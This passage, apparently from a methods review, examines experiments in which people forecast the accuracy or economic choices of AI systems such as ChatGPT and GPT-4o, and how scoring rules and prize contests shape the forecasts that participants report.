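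This pattern could arise if some participants misread the question and reported how likely a person was to solve the problem, or how confident they were in their own answer, which they had just given on the same screen. But 0.32 is about half of 0.65, so if everyone else expected ChatGPT to do equally well on every problem, about half of the group would have had to answer as if the question were about people. That seems far too many for a group that had passed a comprehension question about the task.

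It is harder to exclude the possibility that people wrote 50% to mean "no idea" when they couldn't solve a problem. If everyone thought ChatGPT had a 90% chance on every problem, but five in eight reports on the hardest problems were 50% for this reason, the average on those problems would be 65%, as observed. Such a report would have cost the forecaster only 1.6 cents. The human group provides some evidence against this explanation, because its forecasts for the hardest problems fell to about 30%, which writing 50% alone can't explain. But people may find it easier to judge other people than to judge ChatGPT. Counting the 50% reports on the hardest problems would test the explanation directly.

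The high forecasts are less reliable evidence of what participants believed. Of all first forecasts about ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those about people. Participants who reported 100% may not have been certain, since a forecaster who was 95% sure and rounded up lost only a fortieth of a cent on average. ChatGPT failed almost one problem in five, yet reporting 100% every time would have won 82% of the prizes, against 85% for reporting 82% every time. Only 3% of participants in the ChatGPT group reported 100% every time, so most of the 100% reports came from people who varied their answers.

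The gap between 43% and 14% is good evidence that participants who predicted ChatGPT rated it more highly, but poor evidence of how many were certain. People in both groups may have had the same habit of rounding up, and those who predicted ChatGPT thought success likely more often, so they had more occasions to round up. Reports don't always bunch at round numbers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated the chance that a person in a picture was over 21, and their first reports were not concentrated at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. However, a photograph may give people less reason to feel sure than a fourth-grade sum does.

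Most of the difference in slope could come from people's higher opinion of ChatGPT's ability, so the comparison doesn't establish that they rely on human difficulty half as much when they judge ChatGPT. Reports can't exceed 100%, so anyone who thinks highly of ChatGPT has less room to distinguish easy problems from very easy ones. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked at only the most optimistic tenth of the human group, the slope was −0.35, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

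The two groups also had different introductions. Participants forecasting ChatGPT's performance watched it write a cover letter, explain wormholes and attempt a logic puzzle, while those forecasting human performance read a description of the people who had taken the test. Watching ChatGPT give fluent answers may have raised expectations, which could explain some of the 16-point gap in average forecasts.

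### After one success or failure

For the updated forecast, participants first predicted the result on one of the ten hardest problems. They then saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem and forecast the hard one again. Dreyfuss and Raux randomly varied whether the result they saw was a success or a failure and whether that problem was easy or hard for people.

If people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for ChatGPT, they should lower their forecasts more when it fails an easy problem than a hard one, and raise them more when it solves a hard problem than an easy one. The forecasts followed both patterns. For each extra point of difficulty in the revealed problem, the change from the first forecast about ChatGPT to the updated one was 0.164 points higher after a success and 0.076 points higher after a failure. Over the range of problems used, the difference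 between the hardest and easiest problems was about 13 points for successes and 5 points for failures. The effects were larger in the human group, at 0.205 and 0.159 points per point of difficulty.

A bored participant would repeat her first number, which would shrink all these changes but favour neither easy nor hard problems. Other measures of updating are less protected against such low-effort answers. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a scripted AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Their reported beliefs about its accuracy changed by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. Their beliefs may have changed too little, or they may have held accurate beliefs but been slow to report them.

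### People who failed the comprehension questions

Dreyfuss and Raux dropped participants who failed attention checks or the comprehension question for each task. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), the experiment's public registration, listed these exclusions before the data came in, so they were not chosen to suit the results, though they may still distort them.

The researchers kept 911 of 971 people in the ChatGPT group and 222 of 244 in the human group. These exclusions could hardly have changed the results for the first forecasts. If all 60 people excluded from the ChatGPT group had given the same forecast for every problem, including them would have changed the slope only from −0.32 to −0.30.

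The updated forecasts are more vulnerable to selection bias, because only 809 of the 971 participants in the ChatGPT group remained, compared with 231 of 244 in the human group. Participants in the ChatGPT group failed the relevant question more often when they had seen ChatGPT fail. Dreyfuss and Raux recruited more people to replace those lost, but this did not necessarily restore the same mix of people. Some of those lost may have had so much faith in ChatGPT that they misremembered or disbelieved its failure, and they would probably have revised their forecasts least.

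This dropout affects comparisons between successes and failures most. The comparison between easy and hard failures is still valid if equal shares dropped out of both groups, but more people may have dropped out after easy failures, because it is harder to believe that ChatGPT failed a fourth-grade problem than a high-school one. Suppose an extra tenth of those who saw an easy failure dropped out, none of them would have changed their forecast, and the rest lowered theirs by 20 points. Including the extra dropouts would reduce the average fall to 18 points, and a 2-point change is noticeable when the difference between easy and hard failures is only 5 points. The 13-point effect among successes doesn't depend on anyone accepting that ChatGPT had failed.

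### Choices and a different payment rule

If small payments make probability reports unreliable, choices with larger payments offer a check. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign sixty problems to an AI or a person, one at a time, and showed them each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind, for up to $2. Giving the AI all the problems instead of only the hard ones meant 1.2 fewer successes on average, a loss of about 12 cents if each success paid the same.

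When the AI was named Morgan and typed out its answers, 34% of participants made this mistake, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Someone who thinks in terms of general ability will see the AI beat people on hard problems and conclude that it must also be better at easy ones, and the human-like presentation seems to have encouraged this. The black-box presentation also lowered participants' opinion of the AI, but the difference was still about 20 percentage points after adjusting for their initial beliefs. This result does not depend on participants stating probabilities, so careless reporting is unlikely to be the only cause of the slopes in the main experiment.

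The same paper includes an experiment in which about 900 current or prospective parents judged a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Participants earned 10 cents if their forecast was within ten percentage points of the chatbot's success rate. This rule is easy to explain, but it rewards a different forecast than the binarized rule does. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly and a 40% chance that it answers only 40% correctly. Her probability that it answers a random question correctly is 70%, which she should report under the binarized rule. Under the ten-point rule, she would never be paid for reporting 70%, so she should report something near 90%.

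Parents who had just seen an answer that unreasonably missed the point, such as advice on baby food in reply to a question about car seats, gave forecasts 14 points lower than those who had seen an equally useless but more understandable answer. Both groups faced the same rule, so the comparison is sound. Neither group's average is comparable to the 80% from the mathematics experiment, because participants there forecast a different quantity.

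### Forecasting a model without a name

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants predicted how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised their prediction. The study collected 18,972 of these pairs of predictions, using questions from two widely used collections of AI tests that cover subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants received a flat $2.50 for fifteen pairs, which took about twelve minutes, with no stated bonus for accuracy.

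The researchers could not have paid such a bonus for the question as they asked it. It concerned a hypothetical model, and they named no real one, so there was no outcome to score. A participant might think that GPT-4 would succeed with probability 90% and a small open model with probability 40%. Her forecast then depends on which model she has in mind, and two people who agree about every real model may give different numbers. The researchers could have fixed this by drawing one model at random from a published list, because they could then have scored the forecast and paid the bonus.

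Because people received flat pay, they may also have rushed through the survey. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise their forecast at all, which was the quickest way to finish. But their revisions were more predictable than random clicking would be. A language model trained on the survey, given one pair that had changed people's forecasts and one that hadn't, could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

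Vafa and colleagues supplied outcomes afterwards, by comparing estimated beliefs with the answers of eight real models. They scored a belief b with the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. With α = 1 this is the linear rule, which favours extreme reports. Since nobody's pay depended on the formula, it gave no one a reason to misreport. It measures how useful beliefs are for deciding when to use a model, and it can't tell whether they are calibrated.

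On this measure, GPT-4 ranked first when right and wrong answers counted equally and last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But in the second case GPT-4 scored only slightly below the best model, 0.379 against 0.392. With so much weight on errors, that gap reflects a difference of one or two percentage points in people's average confidence about questions the model got wrong. The scores were also calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions and statistical estimates of people's beliefs, so the ranking at this extreme is weak evidence.

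They also ran a small comparison with people. Participants knew that the answers came from either AI systems or humans, but not which, and their forecasts matched the humans' results better than the AI systems'. Comparing the same forecasts with both sets of results tests how well people's usual way of generalising fits AI systems and humans. Dreyfuss and Raux's design also captures what people expect of an AI when they know they are judging one.

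### Giving people and AI the same record

ChatGPT was better than the average person at the TIMSS problems, so forecasters were right to rate it higher. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by choosing language models whose trivia scores matched those of particular people. Their 203 participants answered sets of twelve questions and estimated how many an AI or another person had got right, for a bonus of up to $2 based on their accuracy.

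Without feedback, participants rated the AI 3.0 questions above themselves and another person only 0.8 above. With feedback after every set, the gap shrank, but by the sixteenth set they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than people who had performed equally well. This gap is a mistake about AI that a general habit such as rounding can't easily explain, because such a habit would affect estimates of both AI and people.

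In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 participants the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. They attributed the sequences to an AI predicting share prices, a person doing the same, or rolls of dice. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. One of these decisions, drawn at random, paid £0.75 if correct.

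Like any payment for a correct guess, this one reveals only whether a participant thinks success is more or less than 50% likely, but it gives a stronger incentive. A participant who was 70% sure of success and said otherwise lost 1.25 pence on average, after accounting for the 1-in-24 chance that the decision counted. Participants were 61 percentage points more likely to count on a person after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 56 points for the AI and 30 for dice. The main planned test found no significant difference between the AI and the person, although a regression on the individual decisions did. The dice clearly differed from both.

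Most sequences had occurred several times in the researchers' data, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure, so Herold and colleagues could choose which outcome determined a participant's payment. Because they also wanted to study reactions to good and bad feedback, they gave half of the participants outcomes that made the most common answers correct and the other half outcomes that made them wrong. In the AI group, participants averaged 16.5 correct answers out of 24 with the first set of outcomes and 8.0 with the second. All the outcomes were real, and a participant who took each sequence at face value still did best by answering honestly. But a participant who knew how the researchers picked the outcomes would have expected the most common answer to be right only about half the time, whatever she thought of the AI.

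## Predicting the choices an AI makes for a user

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the amount of a user's money that an AI should wager or give away depends on what the user wants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people can predict the choices an AI makes in such cases.

In January 2025, researchers recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants first made nine economic choices for themselves, for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then learned that the researchers had asked an AI chatbot to decide the same nine problems, plus a new one, on a user's behalf. For each problem, they predicted the chatbot's average answer. Each prediction "within 10% of the AI's average response" earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know this.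 The average participant took thirteen minutes and earned $4.15, at most a dollar of it from the ten predictions.

### What participants predicted

The table shows averages for the nine problems that participants also faced themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Problem | Participants' own choices | Their predictions about the AI | GPT-4o |
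|---|---|---|---|
| Wager out of 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Wager out of 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger out of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift out of 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Gift out of 100 tokens, doubled on the way | 29 | 33 | 64 |
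| Gift out of 100 tokens, halved on the way | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to GPT-4o's. In the other, the first wager, participants expected the AI to bet more than people do, but it bet much less. He and colleagues still give this problem a score of 0.15, as if predictions had gone 15% of the way towards the AI's choice, because their measure compares distances and ignores direction.

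Participants' predictions were also correlated with their own choices. For every ten more tokens out of 100 that participants gave away, they predicted on average that the AI would give away 3.5 more. For the other problems with a numerical answer, the figure was between 3.7 and 4.9. People who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma put the AI's cooperation rate 15 points higher than people who defected did. Participants who used AI at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than the rest.

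The tenth problem, a gift out of 200 tokens, tested whether people were just repeating their earlier answers. Participants had not made this choice themselves, but those who had been generous in the other gift problems predicted a more generous AI here too. Their wagers explained much less of the variation in predictions than their gifts did. Participants were therefore probably not just repeating themselves, although one could have doubled the gift she remembered making out of 100 tokens.

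A later version of the paper adds a separate group of 300 people who predicted other people's choices. They expected an average gift of 24 tokens out of 100, whereas the original group expected 32 from the AI. In seven of the nine problems, the two groups' predictions differed in the right direction, so people expected the AI to choose differently from humans. But they underestimated the difference in gifts. The two groups' average predictions were 8 tokens apart, while GPT-4o gave 22 tokens more than people did. In six of the nine problems, predictions about people were more strongly linked to the predictor's own choices than predictions about the AI were, so people do not project their own choices only onto AI.

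### Which number a payment rule elicits

All these figures are averages of participants' reports, and a participant's best report depends on the payment rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that the AI's average gift is 50 tokens, a 35% chance that it is 20 and a 20% chance that it is zero. Let Y be the true average, r her report and F(y) her probability that Y is at most y.

If her pay falls with the squared error, she wants to minimise the expected value of (r − Y)². The derivative with respect to r is 2r − 2E[Y], which is zero when r equals E[Y], the mean of her beliefs about Y.

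If a forecaster's pay falls linearly with her absolute error, raising her report by one token adds a token of error when the actual token count is lower and removes one when it is higher. Her expected error is smallest when she thinks the two are equally likely, so she reports her median.

A researcher can also tilt the absolute error, by charging 1 − α for each token of overestimate and α for each token of underestimate. Raising the report by one token then costs her, on average,

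(1 − α)F(r) − α[1 − F(r)] = F(r) − α,

which is zero when F(r) = α. This elicits a quantile, the number that Y has a chance α of not exceeding, and with α = ½ it is the median again. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, proves a more general version and notes that risk aversion can distort such reports as it does under the quadratic rule. Kiefer's remedy resembles Karni's method. A computer draws a threshold at random. If the threshold is above her report, she gets a bet that pays a prize when Y is at or below the threshold, and otherwise she gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability α. The bet is the better of the two exactly when F at the threshold exceeds α, so she should switch at the quantile, whatever her attitude to risk.

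If she instead wins a bonus whenever Y is within c tokens of her report r, her chance of winning is F(r + c) − F(r − c), where F is her cumulative distribution for Y. Her best report is the centre of the window of width 2c that she thinks is most likely to contain Y. If her belief is smooth, the probability density is the same at both edges of that window, because otherwise she could raise her chance of winning by shifting the window towards the denser edge.

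| What lowers her pay | What the rule elicits | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 29.5 |
| Absolute error | Median | 20 |
| Absolute error, with overestimates costing nine times as much | 10th percentile | 0 |
| Missing by more than 5 tokens | Centre of the likeliest window | 50 |

Each of the four reports is honest under its own scoring rule. In the last row, any report from 45 to 55 does equally well. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore argues that a researcher must either announce the scoring rule in advance or name the statistic she wants and use a rule that fits it.

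*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that a hit-or-miss bonus, paid only when the forecast is close enough to the outcome, is essentially the only kind of rule that elicits the centre of the most likely window. Shrinking the window brings this centre closer to the mode, the single most likely value. For a count, such as the number of tasks solved, paying only for an exact match elicits the mode. But for a quantity that can take any value, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) cites a 2014 proof that no scoring rule elicits the mode for every belief with a density.

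### A band that widens with the answer

"Within 10% of the AI's average response" most naturally means within 10% of the value of that average. If the average is 60, predictions from 54 to 66 win, but if it is 10, only predictions from 9 to 11 do. Some participants may instead have understood it as within ten tokens of the average.

Under the relative reading, a report r wins when 0.9Y ≤ r ≤ 1.1Y, which means Y lies between r/1.1 and r/0.9. The width of this range is about 0.2r, so a higher report covers more possible averages. Suppose a forecaster has no idea what the AI will do and considers every average from 0 to 100 equally likely. A report of 50 wins if the average is between 45.5 and 55.6, a 10.1% chance. A report of 90 wins if it is between 81.8 and 100, an 18.2% chance. For reports above 90, part of the range lies above 100, where it adds no chance of winning, so a report of 100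 has only a 9.1% chance. Her best report is therefore 90, although the mean and median of her beliefs are both 50. With a fixed band of ten tokens either way, every report from 10 to 90 would have the same 20% chance.

According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, businesses often score forecasts by percentage error, which favours forecasts that are much too low. For a forecast r and an outcome Y, the penalty is |r − Y|/Y, so the same miss counts for more when the outcome is small. Someone who considers every value from 1 to 100 equally likely should report 10, the median after weighting each value by 1/Y.

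The 10% band raises a forecaster's best report less when she is more certain of the answer. If her beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 50 tokens, her best report is about 51 with a standard deviation of 10 tokens and about 56 with a standard deviation of 20.

### Whether the payment explains the findings

The relative band can only push predictions up, but predictions were too low in five of the nine problems: the four gift problems and the second wager. An upward pull would have brought those predictions closer to GPT-4o's choices, so the underlying misperception may be larger than the table shows. The band might have contributed to the errors in the other four problems, where predictions were too high. But in three of those four, participants still predicted a lower number for the AI than the average person chose, so only the first wager looks like the result of an upward pull.

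Few people probably noticed the advantage of high reports, either. Someone with no idea of the answer earned an average of 1.8 cents by reporting 90 and 1.0 cents by reporting 50, but would have needed the algebra above to work this out. And an incentive that affects everyone equally can't make generous people predict a more generous AI than other people do.

Like the ten-point bonus that Dreyfuss and Raux paid parents, this payment rewards betting on the most likely case, which can distort reports in either direction. Suppose a participant is 60% sure that the AI gives like the average person, about 27 tokens, and 40% sure that it splits the 100 tokens evenly. The mean of her beliefs is 36, partway to GPT-4o's 49, but she should report something close to 27. If many participants reasoned this way, the averages in the table exaggerate how human they expected the AI to be, though most would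 still have been wrong about which case was more likely. The payment can also distort the link between participants' predictions and their own choices, because someone who is 60% sure that the AI chooses as she does should report her own choice in full, while someone who is only 40% sure may ignore it.

Guessing the middle of the scale could also explain some of the results. In the second wager, the delayed payment, the prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game, the average prediction was within seven points of the midpoint, and so were the human averages in two of them. Participants who had no idea and chose the middle would have produced similar group averages. The gift problems are more informative because GPT-4o's own choices there were fairly close to the midpoint. Midpoint guesses and the relative band would both have raised predictions towards the truth, yet participants expected the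 AI to give away only about 30% of its tokens. The gift problems are therefore the study's best evidence that people overestimate how closely an AI's choices resemble human ones.

### How the researchers established the AI's average

To estimate GPT-4o's average choice, the researchers asked it to answer with a single number and no reasoning. They recorded the probabilities it assigned to the 20 most likely first tokens (the units of text a language model produces), which covered 99.6% of the total probability on average. They then weighted each number by its probability to calculate the average answer without sampling. Because the probabilities vary slightly between queries, they repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

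The instructions told participants that the researchers had asked the AI each question "thousands of times". They did not literally do this with GPT-4o, but a list of probabilities describes its answers at least as well as thousands of samples would, so the difference does not change the best prediction. Before they collected any data, the researchers named GPT-4o and the number of queries in the study's registration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), so they could not later choose the model that made participants look most mistaken.

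The researchers used Google's Gemini models for comparison, but Google did not provide such probabilities for them, so the researchers queried each model 1,000 times per problem. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, the average of 1,000 runs is typically off by 0.6 tokens, and the average of 100 runs by 2 tokens. This difference matters with a relative band, because in the first wager a prediction had to be within 1.2 tokens of GPT-4o's average. A model that reasons before it answers must also be sampled repeatedly, because its final number depends on its reasoning, which can vary between runs.

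Participants never saw the model's name, but their earnings depended heavily on which model it was. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 93%, Gemini 1.5 Pro never and Gemini 1.5 Flash 50%. Someone who correctly predicted GPT-4o-mini's choice would have earned nothing. The researchers could pay for accuracy because the model was real, unlike the unnamed one in the study by Vafa and colleagues, but participants still had to guess which chatbot they were forecasting. The main result holds for most of the other models. Across nine problems and four models, predictions were closer to the AI's average than to the human average in only five of 36 cases, none of which involved GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

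A user may learn little about the one choice an AI will make for her, even from a perfect forecast of its average choice. An average gift of 50 tokens could come from an AI that gives everything half the time and nothing the other half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average is also the probability that the AI cooperates in a single run, so the researchers could have asked forecasters about one randomly chosen run, as Healy recommends, and paid them by the binarized rule. For the other problems, the same rule with a squared error would have elicited the mean, the number they compared with GPT-4o's average.

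### Predicting how well an AI will stand in for you

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, told participants that the AI they were forecasting was Anthropic's Claude. Their analysis covers 267 Americans who made thirteen choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices, another received her instructions, and both predicted her next thirteen choices. The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%. Participants also picked one of the two copies to decide for them. When one copy did better than the other, 56% of participants had picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

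Participants then guessed how many of the thirteen choices each copy had predicted correctly, and earned 25 cents for each exact match. Because the answer is a count, this payment rewards participants for reporting the number they think is most likely. Ellis and Huang subtract one guess from the other to measure which copy a participant thought was better and by how much, but the difference between two such numbers can be misleading.

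Suppose a participant thinks the first copy has a 40% chance of getting ten right, a 30% chance of six and a 30% chance of five, and is sure the second will get nine. Her best guesses are ten and nine, but she expects only 7.3 correct choices on average from the first copy, so she has good reason to pick the second. The 18% of participants who picked the copy with the lower guess may therefore have been consistent. The rule might also partly explain why people greatly overestimated the difference between the two copies.

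### Participants who ask an AI

Paying for accuracy also gives people a reason to look up the answer. He and colleagues showed participants the exact instructions the chatbot had received, which forecasters need to know what they are predicting. But anyone could paste those instructions into a chatbot, add the problem and read off an answer. The payment would still reward honesty, since a participant who did this would report what she now believes, but the researchers would no longer learn what she believed about the AI before she asked it.

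The study's software recorded when participants copied text from the page, and 33 of them (11%) did so at least once. Their predictions of GPT-4o's choices had about 15% less error than other participants' predictions. They were also closer to the choices of both Gemini models, though not to those of GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that at least some of the 33 consulted a chatbot, although people also copy text for other reasons. When these participants were excluded, the average predictions moved even less of the way towards GPT-4o, and the link between participants' predictions and their own choices hardly changed. It was useful to check that link because anyone who used a chatbot for both their predictions and their own choices would have created a link between them.

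The software would have missed anyone who retyped a problem or photographed the screen. If such people existed, they probably made the group's predictions more accurate, so they can't explain why the predictions were so far from GPT-4o's choices. Ellis and Huang instead excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions. That check works for written answers, but a participant can type in a number from a chatbot. Larger prizes would make the problem worse because they increase the reward for consulting an AI as well as for careful thought.

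## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When people predict choices that GPT-4o has already made, researchers can pay them for accuracy as soon as the survey ends. Forecasts of what AI will do by 2030 or 2040 are harder to pay for, because the outcome is years away and may never be clear. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, has surveyed a standing panel on such questions about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys.

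The panel launched with 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also included 60 "superforecasters", most of whom had scored in the top 2% in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

| Group | People | Fee per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
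| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Panelists receive the fee whatever they forecast. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, and in the first survey it also offered ten $200 prizes for the best written explanations.

The fees keep the same people answering, so the institute can see how individuals change their minds. In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, it repeated a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The answer scale puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. When the question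 first appeared, the institute had told panelists that it was too subjective ever to resolve, so no accuracy prize encouraged them to answer honestly.

### A score for each kind of question

For most questions, the institute plans to compare forecasts with published data. The scoring rule depends on the kind of answer:

- For a probability, such as the chance that an event happens by 2030, it uses the Brier score.
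- For a quantity such as the share of work hours in which Americans will use generative AI, panelists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The institute scores each with the tilted absolute error, which makes the honest percentile the best report.
- For a single estimate, it uses the squared error, which elicits the mean.

All three rules are proper, but the Brier score hardly penalises rounding a small probability down to zero. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in the ninth survey thought an AI-related catastrophe had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Even at $1,000 per point of score, an expert who believes the chance is 0.3% but reports zero loses less than a cent on average.

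Some panelists also have a stake in the answers. Twenty of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. Superforecasters have a professional stake in questions about forecasting. In the fifth survey, the institute asked them when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, also has an interest in that question. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the institute's summary lost the nuance of the superforecasters' answers.

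### Why a prize for the best forecaster rewards exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But a forecaster competing for a prize wants to outscore the others, and honest reporting may not be the best way to do that.

Suppose ten panelists forecast ten unrelated events. They all believe that each event has an 80% chance, and they are right. Nine of them report 80% every time. The tenth reports 90% every time. On each event that happens, her Brier penalty is 0.01 and theirs is 0.04, so she gains 0.03 on them. On each event that doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.81 and theirs is 0.64, so she falls back by 0.17. Her average penalty is therefore worse than theirs by 0.01 per question. But if k of the ten events fail to happen, her lead over the others is

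0.03(10 − k) − 0.17k = 0.3 − 0.2k,

which is positive if k is 0 or 1. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 38%. If she had been honest, all ten would have tied and she would have had a 10% chance in the tie-break. Exaggerating worsens her expected score and almost quadruples her chance of the prize. With fifty questions, luck matters less, but she would still have a 19% chance.

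The others can reason the same way. If there is only one question and all ten panelists understand the contest, one stable result is for eight to report 100% and two to report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of the prize. Someone who switched from 100% to 0% would share a 20% chance with two others, and someone who switched the other way would share an 80% chance with eight others, so nobody gains by switching. Reporting a number in between wouldn't help either, because somebody more extreme would always win. The average of these reports is 80%, which is what everyone believes, but the median, which the institute usually publishes, is 100%.

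Real panelists don't know each other's beliefs, so they probably exaggerate much less, if at all. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, citing a 2007 analysis of such competition by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler. They write that the incentive for truthfulness might not hold if payments are not linear in accuracy, and that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. This could affect one of the panel's main findings, that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. A contest rewards people for differing from others and for expressing confidence, so it could raise the first figure and lower the second.

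Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe the same incentive in tournaments that pay only the top few forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They add that contests discourage people from sharing what they know. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress offered $50,000 in prizes and attracted so few explanations that the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's ten best forecasters said they had written fewer comments over time because sharing did not benefit them. The institute gives its panelists a reason to explain their forecasts by offering separate prizes for written explanations.

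Contests can also encourage people to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that if the organiser ranks people by their average Brier score, someone who averages 0.09 should skip every event whose chance is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that chance exactly. Murphy and colleagues promise that answering a question will never reduce a panelist's chance of a prize.

A less visible problem could arise when the institute combines scores from different questions. Murphy and colleagues write that they normalise scores by recentring them and scaling them by a standard deviation, and they left the full method to a later update. Subtracting the panel's average does no harm. But suppose the institute divides each penalty on a probability question by the standard deviation of the panel's penalties on that question. That standard deviation depends on the outcome. Call it s₁ if the event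 happens and s₀ if it doesn't. A panelist with belief p then does best with a report r that satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × s₀/s₁.

If half of the panel reports 80% and half reports 90%, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.01 when the event happens, and 0.64 and 0.81 when it doesn't. The standard deviation is 0.015 in the first case and 0.085 in the second. A panelist who believes 80% should therefore report about 96%, even if the institute pays her in exact proportion to her normalised score. The institute could avoid this by choosing the scale before the outcome is known.

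### Choosing the winner by lottery

The simplest repair is to pay everyone in proportion to their score, but that spreads the money thinly. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2018 to keep a single prize and draw the winner by lottery, with better odds for better scores. If there are n forecasters and one question, and S is the quadratic score between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

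(1/n) × [1 + her score − the average score of the others].

These probabilities always add up to one. A forecaster can affect only her own score, and her chance of winning rises linearly with it, so she does best by reporting honestly. As with the binarized rule, there is only one prize, so risk aversion should not matter.

In a lottery among ten panelists, someone who believes an event is 80% likely but reports 90% lowers her chance of winning from 10% to 9.9%. With 339 experts competing for a $10,000 prize, the same misreport would cost her about 30 cents on average. The lottery removes the reward for exaggerating, but the incentive to report truthfully is still weak, as it is whenever many people share a fixed budget.

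Organisers of contests with many questions usually want the best forecaster to win. To help with this, Witkowski and colleagues' method draws a winner for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most questions. Their proof that honesty is best requires forecasters to treat the questions as independent. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because faster progress would raise benchmark scores, investment and electricity use together. An organiser could instead put each person's average score over all the questions into the formula above. Honesty is then best whether or not the questions are related, but skill hardly affects who wins. A panelist whose average score is 0.05 better than that of nine rivals would have a 10.5% chance of the prize.

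### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

All of these payments require a known outcome. If a question has no published answer, the institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. It is also considering peer-based resolution, which would score panelists by comparing their forecasts with other people's.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduces one such method. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and she wins a larger prize the smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully and reach the right answer, her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

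Karger and colleagues show why that expectation is essential with an example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if one forecaster always does the serious work, and the other two know this and expect everyone who does it to reach the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

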